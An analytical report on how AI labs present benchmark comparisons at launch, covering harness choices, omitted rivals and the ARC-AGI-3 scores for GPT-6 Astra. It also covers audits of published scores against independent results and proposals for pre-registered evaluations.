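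In September 2026, Google and OpenAI published different scores for the same two models within a day of each other. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a desktop computer, Google reported 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of 12.8 points. OpenAI reported 70.2% and 65.7%, a gap of 4.5 points. Both companies used partial scores, but Google's results were with a "batch tool" enabled, while OpenAI's covered a subset of tasks that work offline. OpenAI's Claude figure came from the benchmark's creators under the official settings. Neither table was wrong, but OpenAI's was more favorable to its own model.

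Extra attempts have a similar effect. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI gave both models the same number of attempts. Giving four attempts to only one of them would have changed the gap by 11 to 13 points.

Even an extra paragraph of instructions can make a comparison unequal. On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI said it had not optimised the message for the test and that the message resembled one Astra gets in Codex. Fable 5 still scored slightly higher than Astra on both versions of the benchmark.

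### A rival that launched minutes later

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, minutes before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and wrote that its model had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Briefly's *Anthropic improves AI coding with Claude Opus 4.6* gives that score as 65.4% and the next highest as 64.7%, from OpenAI's December model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) then reported 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

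Anthropic could not have included GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that beat it, in its table because there was no page or leaderboard entry to copy a score from. It could not easily have run the test that afternoon either, because OpenAI at first offered the model only in its own Codex products and was still working on access for outside software. Labs sometimes compare against an older rival because it is the newest one that anybody can test.

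OpenAI's table contained only its own models, so it didn't print the comparison either. The press compared the two scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself* reported that the model beat "the just-released Opus 4.6 by 12 percentage points", which it called a significant gap by current standards.

Most of that gap disappears when both models use the same harness. Anthropic had used Terminus 2 and OpenAI had used Codex, according to *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an independent evaluation, ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Terminus 2 and got 64.05%. For Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2, TechInformed found a score of 62.9% (±2.7 points) on the benchmark's public leaderboard, while Anthropic had reported 65.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex's score falls between the two Opus 4.6 scores, so these tests can't show which model was better. Four months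 later, the highest score in Vals AI's Terminus 2 ranking was 73.20%, for the newer GPT-5.5, still below the 77.3% that OpenAI had announced in February.

OpenAI's harness, Codex, does not seem to raise every model's score. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 64.0% in OpenAI's test and 64.7% in Anthropic's. But OpenAI said that its engineers had optimised the harness for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it may also have trained the model to work well there. In that case, 77.3% was a fair description of the product on sale, because customers could only use the model in Codex, but it was weak evidence that one model was 12 points better than the other.

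### Rivals that were one or two days old

Google's main table for Gemini 3.8 Flash did not include Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out a day earlier. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) transcribes the table, which compares 3.8 Flash with its predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the omission, because Google also left out the older Fable 5. Google was selling 3.8 Flash as a cheap "workhorse", so it may have regarded the Fable family, Anthropic's most expensive line, as a different kind of product. Fable models did appear elsewhere on the page. Zeeb (2026) found Fable 5 in a chart of resistance to malicious instructions, where 3.8 Flash did better (*Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*). Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, appeared in a cybersecurity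 chart and did worse than Google's specialised model.

Leaving out Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 probably flattered Google less than it seems to. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google claimed that 3.8 Flash beat "most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, with a score of 73.7%. OpenAI's table gives Fable 5.1 67.4% and Fable 5 69.9% on the same version of the test, so including them would have strengthened the claim. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% to 3.8 Flash's 19.1%, but Google had already reported 51.8% for Opus 5, so readers could see that 3.8 Flash was far behind.

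Google seems to have taken some of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *Agentic Coding*, which lists the same figures for both Flash models and Sonnet 5. Google's figure for GPT-5.6 Terra is about two points higher than the leaderboard's, so it may come from an earlier version or another source. On the leaderboard, Gemini ran in mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose harness, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in Codex and Claude Code. If the choice of harness affected this row, it probably put Google at a disadvantage. Tabbit notes that the table mostly omits the harness and effort level for the other rows.

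OpenAI had one more day than Google, and it did give Fable 5.1 a column. Of the 40 rows in its Astra tables, 17 have a score for Fable 5.1 and 23 have one for Fable 5. Six rows have a score for Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1, and Astra beats Fable 5 in all of them except the Artificial Analysis coding index, where Astra scores 67.0 and Fable 5 scores 67.2. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts Fable 5.1 at 70 on that index, so the blank cell made Astra's deficit look smaller, although the table still showed Opus 5 ahead of Astra.

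Some of these blanks may be there because a leaderboard didn't have the new model yet, and OpenAI attributed the three life-science blanks to refusals. Others are harder to explain by how new Fable 5.1 was. OpenAI reported a Fable 5.1 score for its internal database tasks, so it clearly had access to the model, but for its internal design and data science tasks it reported Fable 5's lower scores instead. It may have run out of time or had technical trouble with those two tests, and nothing public shows that it saw Fable 5.1's scores on them and withheld them.

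A company can also substitute a related model for the rival it names. In OpenAI's comparison table, the scores for Anthropic's Fable on two tests came from Mythos. This probably helped Anthropic, since refusals would have counted against Fable, but the Fable column mixes results from two models.

### ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%

The best-known unequal comparison in OpenAI's table was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human testers. OpenAI listed scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

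The foundation ran Astra in two harnesses on tasks that it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each effort level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model remembers. A model reasons privately before each move, but in the standard harness it loses that reasoning once it has moved and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, adds that this harness also deleted the oldest messages when a conversation passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again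 at every move, with a record of its past actions that kept getting shorter.

The Provider Adapter changes two things. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue without losing everything from the early part. It doesn't give Astra the rules of any game or a tool for solving games.

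Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter. Astra's lowest score with it, using no reasoning effort, is 96.7%, which is 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000, than the 62.7% run in the standard harness, at about $26,000. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. These results suggest that Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had already learned.

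OpenAI's July article confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the official harness, so the 99.9% and the 7.8% are results from different tests. Opus 5's 30.2% almost certainly came from the official harness too, because the foundation didn't announce that it would publish both kinds of score until it released Astra's results. A footnote to the launch table disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, with two changed settings, but not that Sol had used the official one.

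In the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of 55 points. OpenAI's table shows a 92-point jump because it compares Astra in the adapter with Sol in the standard harness, and switching Astra to the adapter adds the other 37 points. The gap may be larger than 55 points when both models use the adapter. In July, OpenAI found that the same two settings raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. If they also nearly tripled its score on the unpublished games, Sol would get about 22% there, and Astra would lead by around 77 points. This estimate is rough because the two sets of games differ, but Astra is far ahead of Sol in either setup, though by less than OpenAI's table shows.

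The number in the table was also the highest of six results. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level, and Astra scored slightly higher at high effort than at maximum. Forlini saw a draft for the press that had 98.6%, the same as the foundation's figure for maximum effort. Choosing the highest result raised the figure to 99.9%, a trivial change compared with the effect of the harness.

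ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scores to compare. ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (a system able to learn any skill a person can) should be able to solve the games without special help. OpenAI argues that its models are trained to keep their earlier reasoning and that customers get this feature in ChatGPT and Codex, so testing without it measures a product that nobody uses.

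Each argument is sound for the question it addresses. ARC Prize agrees, and now labels and publishes both results. But neither argument supports comparing Astra's adapter score with Sol's standard score. OpenAI knew that Sol scored about three times as high with the adapter's settings, because it had published that experiment five weeks earlier.

Few readers noticed the footnote. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat. Willison, however, mentioned both harnesses on his blog and noted that Fable 5 had no published result. In the headline of a later article, The Next Web attributed the number to the harness and "not the model". This overstates the harness's role, since 62.7% was also a record in the standard harness.

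Opus 5's score shows how incomplete a comparison with a rival can be. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness that took the model from 30.2% to clearing every level. The original score was therefore far below the best Opus 5 could do. This doesn't show that Opus 5 was as good as Astra, because clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few moves, and Nvidia's software may do more than OpenAI's adapter. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all above 97%, and the benchmark no longer separated them.

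### Earlier cases

Companies have made uneven comparisons for years. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on the MMLU general-knowledge test, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Google had sampled 32 chains of reasoning from its model for each question and used the most common answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4's score came from a single answer after five worked examples. Google's technical report also compared the models under equal settings. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models were given five examples, and Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both were sampled 32 times, a smaller lead than the one Google had announced.

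Anthropic's Claude 3 table of March 2024 compared the new models with the original GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier, although developers had been using the newer GPT-4 Turbo since November 2023. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for the newer model. OpenAI had published few comparable scores for GPT-4 Turbo, so Anthropic would have had to run many of the tests itself.

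In February 2025, xAI published a chart of scores on a mathematics competition. Grok 3's bars included its score when it answered each problem 64 times and its most common answer was used. The bar for OpenAI's o3-mini showed only its score from one attempt per problem. With one attempt each, o3-mini at high effort scored higher than Grok 3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that critics accused xAI of publishing misleading charts. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared OpenAI's models with each other.

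Taking the most common answer helps a model that is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time with one sample and spreads its errors over many different answers, the most common answer among 64 samples will almost always be right. A bar that combines the two results therefore reflects xAI's extra computing as well as the quality of its model.

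### Testing each model at its best

The usual defence of different settings is that each model should be tested in its best configuration, because a shared harness favours a model whose training happens to suit it. Using Terminus 2 for both models lowered GPT-5.5's score by about five points but Fable 5's by under three, so the comparison still favoured Fable 5.

Some independent organisations also take this approach. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench ranking lists each model only with its best harness, and Snorkel AI runs many of the models on its leaderboard in their makers' own software. A customer choosing between Codex and Claude Code will learn more from a test of those two products than from a test of their models in a harness that neither company sells.

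A company launching a model has to find its rival's best configuration as well as its own, which is difficult. Its engineers may have spent months adapting a harness to their own model, but they know less about the rival's and have little reason to learn more. If the rival's model came out only two days earlier, they may not have had time to try more than the default configuration. The company can avoid this problem by copying the best score the rival has published for its own model, if there is one for the same version of the test.

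The defence also requires the company to treat every model in the table alike, including its own older ones. OpenAI did not do this in its ARC-AGI-3 row. Its reasons for using the adapter are good, but they apply equally to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cost matters too, because a company can often raise its score by paying for more samples or more agents. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, Opus 4.6 led among models in their default configurations, but a system that ran GPT-5.2 repeatedly scored higher at about 11 times the cost. Without a spending limit, the "best configuration" could just be the one with the larger budget.

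## Testing whether launch scores are biased

Most of the uneven comparisons described so far were found by examining a single launch closely, so they can't show how common bias is. Measuring that requires the same check on many models. Epoch AI has compared developers' published scores with its own results on one benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind test whether models do better on the benchmarks that labs advertise than on others. Neither audit considered launch dates, so finding out whether labs present their scores differently just after a rival's launch would require another test.

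### Published scores and outside runs

Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the model's published score with the score Epoch AI measured.

Epoch AI tests every model the same way. The model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples, and runs at its default temperature (which controls how random its answers are). Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark and averages the results, so one lucky run has little effect.

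| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Reported gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
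| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations but not small ones, because with these standard errors a gap had to reach about four to six points to be significant.

There is weak evidence of a smaller bias. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap for the seven was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

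The test also allows for more chance variation than it should. A model that answers 73% of 198 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 198), or 3.2 points, the figure in the table for Claude Opus 4.1. Most of that is uncertainty about how the model would do on a different set of questions. But Anthropic and Epoch AI used the same questions, so this uncertainty largely cancels out in the difference between their scores. Researchers could detect smaller gaps if developers published their models' answers to each question.

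The audit covered only one model per developer, so it also missed a known disagreement. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI thinks the two used different settings, but it couldn't identify the difference because testers often don't publish their prompts or temperatures.

GPQA Diamond is easier to reproduce than most benchmarks on a launch page, because testers can change little besides the prompt and sampling settings. When Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tried different prompts and temperatures on an open model, the average score stayed between 74% and 80%. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI later dropped, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Agreement on science questions is therefore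 weak evidence that scores for coding or computer use are reliable.

### Wider comparisons

*Close, But How Close?*, an audit whose methodology is described in *How We Built This*, compared developers' scores with outside scores from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI across more benchmarks, using data up to 21 March 2026. On average, developers' scores were only about 0.2 points higher.

This agrees with the GPQA result, but only 15 benchmarks had enough matching scores. The audit also excluded gaps more than three standard deviations from a benchmark's average, to keep data errors from distorting the results. That is sensible, but it would also exclude any exaggeration that large. The project's own review found 27 methodological issues, including a bias towards reasoning models.

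Other records show much more disagreement. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results and found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these disagreements may be between two organisations that didn't develop the model, and the organisations may have used different settings. For instance, in *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) trace two MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, to different harnesses. The 94 cases therefore don't show that developers exaggerate half the time.

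The bigger problem is that most scores have no second score to check them against. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 pairs. For those, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, while the outsiders' records contained 17% of them on average. Scores reported only by the developer were most common on agentic benchmarks, which test models on long tasks with tools and are where the harness matters most.

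### Accurate scores on a misleading page

The reported gap can be measured only where the developer published a score, so even a perfect audit of gaps can't detect selective reporting. If the invented company Northgate published only its LabQuiz scores, which match the outside tester's, its reported gap would be zero and readers would never learn that Alder 3 lost on DeskWork.

Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA Diamond score passed Epoch AI's test, although Meta had put a different version of the model on Chatbot Arena.

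A company can also report its own score accurately but understate its rival's, so an auditor should compare leads as well as scores.

Checking a model's lead over a rival requires knowing where the rival's score came from. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only eight of the developers reran the comparison models under one set-up, and 22 copied some or all of the scores from other reports.

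### Advertised and unadvertised benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around the missing rows by using benchmarks that outsiders ran. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on one number for the model's ability and two for the benchmark:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

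To look for gaming, the researchers estimated each model's ability separately from benchmarks that labs had "optimized for" and from those they hadn't. A benchmark counted as optimized for if any of eight leading labs had ever publicly reported a score on it, even without evidence that a lab had trained for it. If labs train for the tests they advertise, or advertise only the tests that suit their models, the models should look more capable on the advertised ones.

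The unadvertised benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left nine advertised benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unadvertised ones that had results for the most models.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so the two estimates are comparable only if they have at least one benchmark in common. The researchers put one benchmark, the anchor, in both sets and fixed its difficulty and slope. Because the choice of anchor could affect the answer, they repeated the comparison with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results. (The paper refers to 20 anchors, although nine and ten make 19.)

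On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. The paper calls this a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or eleven weeks.

The researchers then checked how often chance would produce such a difference. For each anchor, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal sets 100 times and estimated ability from each set. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the advantage was not statistically significant.

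But nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a substantial bias. If the differences between random splits roughly follow a normal distribution, the average p-value implies that the advantage would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. The ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of each other, so the test could have missed a bias large enough to reorder the whole top ten.

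The result also depends on which benchmarks outsiders happened to run. The unadvertised ones included a factory-building video game, a creative writing test and GeoBench, a geography test based on images. Models might do worse on these because labs care more about coding than about video games, even if no lab was trying to inflate its launch scores. The paper reports that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, and describes this as weak evidence of specialisation.

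The definition of "optimized for" is a more serious limitation for launch pages because it treats the labs as a group. Once OpenAI has reported a benchmark, that benchmark counts as advertised for Anthropic too, even if Anthropic left it out because of a poor score. The test could therefore miss the omissions that make one company's page misleading. The researchers also avoided models heavily optimized for a single benchmark, which makes sense when measuring general ability but removes some of the cases that a search for gaming should find. Google DeepMind, whose models were among those tested, funded the work and employed two of its five authors.

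### Launches just after a rival's

No published study appears to have tested whether launch pages become more flattering just after a rival's launch. The closest research, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that shares with more exposure to AI did better than others around major releases, but it did not examine what the developers published.

A direct test would compare launches in the week after a rival's major launch with launches that had no rival launch nearby. Companies often launch close together by chance, so many launches in that week would not be timed in response to the rival. But a company that keeps its planned date can still rewrite its launch page after seeing the rival's scores. The test would therefore measure how a rival's recent launch affects which benchmarks a company selects and how inflated its scores are, whether or not the company moved its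 date.

The number of isolated launches depends heavily on how "isolated" is defined. If six equally active developers make 39 launches a year at random, as in *SLR-Eval*, about 46% of launches fall within a week after a rival's, which gives two groups of similar size. But if an isolated launch must have no rival launch within two weeks on either side, only about 8% qualify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* had the same problem when measuring bond yields, and used a regression that allows several launches to affect the same day. Researchers could do something similar by recording the number of days since each rival's last launch.

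Researchers can test for bias most directly by measuring whether a company drops benchmarks on which its rival leads. Suppose the launch page for Northgate's previous model, Alder 2, listed ten benchmarks, and outside tests show Birch 2 ahead of Alder 3 on four of them and behind on six. If Northgate leaves two of the four and one of the six off Alder 3's launch page, it has dropped 50% of its losses and 17% of its wins, a difference of 33 percentage points. Researchers would check whether this difference is larger after a rival's launch. They should also check the system card for the missing scores, because moving a bad score there is less misleading than withholding it.

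A new benchmark released alongside a model is another possible sign of bias. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on testing AI for mental health, points out that a company may do this because the old tests have become too easy or the model can do something new. But the company may also want to signal that it is ahead of competitors, especially if its model comes top. Writing a good test usually takes longer than a week, so a company reacting to a rival's launch would mostly have to choose from tests it already had.

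Researchers could also measure the share of rows in a launch table that the new model wins. This share is hard to interpret because a strong new rival should lower it, but leaving that rival out of the table should raise it. They could compare it with the share the new model wins against the same rival on a fixed set of outside tests.

The last outcome is the reported gap, preferably for both the company's score and the rival's. If the four outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would still look significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time. The researchers should therefore name their main outcome before collecting the data.

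### How many launches the test needs

The 2025 dataset of launch announcements includes 112 that reported at least one benchmark. Suppose 56 of them came in the week after a rival's launch and 56 were isolated. For each one, researchers record whether the company dropped any benchmark on which its rival led, and the answer is yes about half the time. The smallest difference between the groups that they would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% threshold, is

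2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percentage points. Companies would have to drop such a benchmark in something like 63% of launches after a rival's and 37% of isolated ones. If the true figures were 55% and 45%, the test would probably find nothing.

| Launches | Split between the groups | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 20 and 19 | 45 points |
| 112 | 56 and 56 | 26 points |
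| 112 | 28 and 84 | 31 points |
| 338 | 169 and 169 | 15 points |
| 784 | 392 and 392 | 10 points |

The 338 launches come from *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI coding that lists frontier and major open-weight releases from January 2025 to October 2026. It gives only the month of each release, so researchers would have to find the exact dates. It also lists variants such as GPT-5 pro separately, and some of these may not have had their own launch page.

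The test would be even weaker for reactive launches. If 26% of the launches in the week after a rival's were reactive, as in the earlier example, and all of them dropped a benchmark on which the rival led, the rate for the whole group would rise only from 50% to 63%.

Testing the gap between reported and outside scores takes fewer launches than testing a yes-or-no outcome, because the gap is measured in points. If gaps vary between launches with a standard deviation of four points, 112 launches would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.1 points in the average gap. But each launch would need an outside score on the same benchmark, and few have one.

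### Other explanations for a difference

A large difference between the groups would not prove that companies were reacting to rivals. Companies that frequently launch models have more launches just after a rival's, and they may also write different launch pages. Researchers should therefore compare launches by the same company, and flagship models with other flagships.

A company may also choose when to launch based on how good its model is. In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot's Kimi K3 and took the top place on Artificial Analysis's index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports speculation that American labs hold trained models in reserve to release after a rival's launch, but says that no public evidence confirms it. A company that did this could launch only after checking that its model was better than the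 rival's, and so lead on most benchmarks without selecting favorable ones.

Companies also stop using benchmarks that are too easy or faulty, and may happen to do so during a busy period for launches. Faults are common enough that a company could use them as an excuse to drop a benchmark at almost any time. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The agent makes mistakes, but it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had identified independently. Researchers could allow for faulty benchmarks by checking whether other companies dropped the same one in the same month.

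The gap between a developer's score and an outside score can mislead in the days after a launch. Epoch AI found that hosting companies ran a newer open model noticeably worse than established ones, and some of the hosts' errors counted as wrong answers. An outside score from the first day may therefore be too low, which makes the developer's score look inflated. Models can also change after release. *GardenBench* found signs that GPT-5.6 Sol got worse within days in July 2026, around the time OpenAI reported changes to it. Outsiders should test every model after the same delay, and preferably more than once.

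### Registering tests before launch

If a company registered its list of benchmarks in advance, as suggested earlier, researchers would no longer have to guess from older launch pages which results are missing. If it registered the list before a rival's launch, they could also compare the list with what the company published afterwards. The model, company and season would be the same in both, so none of these could explain a difference.

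For example, Northgate might register 12 benchmarks for Alder 3 on 1 May, then report only nine of them at launch on 14 May, two days after Birch 2 comes out. Outside tests might show Birch 2 ahead on five of the original 12, including all three that Northgate left out. If Northgate had dropped three at random, the chance that Birch 2 would lead on all three is 10 in 220, or 4.5%. That one launch would provide about as much evidence as a study of many launches without registered lists.

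The list should also fix the harness, effort level, number of attempts and rule for choosing rivals, because small changes can alter a comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators asked for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format therefore understated o3's improvement over o1.

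*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) says that registration discourages researchers from changing their methods after seeing the results but doesn't necessarily stop them. A company could run its tests first and register only the ones it liked. Nothing would prevent this, but the list would still show whether the company changed its choice of tests after the rival's launch. The company could also register several lists and reveal only the best, but a public registry that showed every list would prevent that.

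AI companies don't seem to do this yet. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed safety reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none specified in advance what results would prove its conclusions wrong. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a registered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, partly because the scheme is so new. Companies could use Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations, as a template.

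Without waiting for the companies, an independent evaluator could register a set of benchmarks and test every major model on them a week after launch. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did something similar. On 25 March 2026, it registered its methods and a rule for which future models it would test, then applied the methods to six models released later by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An evaluator's table would use benchmarks that neither the company nor its rival had chosen, though it would not reveal what a company had withheld.

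*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that labs go further by agreeing on a set of tests and signing a joint report of the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers initially complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but Volvo got it five months later. AI labs could likewise improve their models to suit the agreed tests, but unlike a car, a model can memorise the answers, so some questions would have to stay secret.

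## Reading one launch from start to finish

GPT-6 Astra is a good launch to work through because outside testers published results the day it came out, 3 September 2026. It also has an obvious rival for comparison, since Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier.

### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and described it as state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Further down the page, it called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date".

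OpenAI opened with charts of five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, which tests office workflows across business software. Astra leads on all five. The full tables, after several edits, have 40 rows, of which 27 include at least one rival's score. Astra leads in 21 of these, ties in one and trails in five. OpenAI published the five trailing results in the tables but not in the opening charts.

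Astra beats Fable 5.1 in 15 of the 17 rows with scores for both. Fable 5.1 leads in the other two, Humanity's Last Exam (65.0% to 57.2%) and Artificial Analysis's general index (65.7 to 61.2). *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) nevertheless told Chinese readers that Astra had beaten Fable 5.1 across the board in OpenAI's tests.

The comparison with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, is even more one-sided. Astra does better in all 38 rows that have a score for both models.

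### What outside testers found

On launch day, Artificial Analysis found no overall improvement. According to figures Willison quoted that day, it gave Astra 61 on its general index, which matched Sol but trailed Fable 5.1 by five points and also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On its index of coding agents (models working inside programming software), Astra scored 67 and Fable 5.1 scored 70.

The Next Web reported that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark had fallen from 92% to 51%, but that the model had got worse at banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning. Astra also scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. By the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time.

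This makes it look more suspicious that OpenAI left GDPval off the launch page. EconoTimes (2026) connected the missing result to OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to economic work. But nobody has shown that OpenAI ran GDPval on Astra and disliked the score. Artificial Analysis also measured a gain of about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, its test of multi-week office projects, so the evidence on professional work is mixed.

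Other outside assessments were mixed. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d’OpenAI* (2026) reported that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI had found a major advance, although it praised Astra's agentic programming and lower hallucination rate. Epoch AI was more favourable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first on Epoch AI's capability index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 (164) and Sol (162). Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

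Some of OpenAI's scores can be checked against later results from Artificial Analysis on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tester | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI's page | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| | Artificial Analysis | 59.1% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| AutomationBench, tasks completed | OpenAI's page | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| | Artificial Analysis | 41.6% | not given | 32.1% |
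| DeepSWE | OpenAI's page | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% |
| | Artificial Analysis | 68% | 72% | not given |

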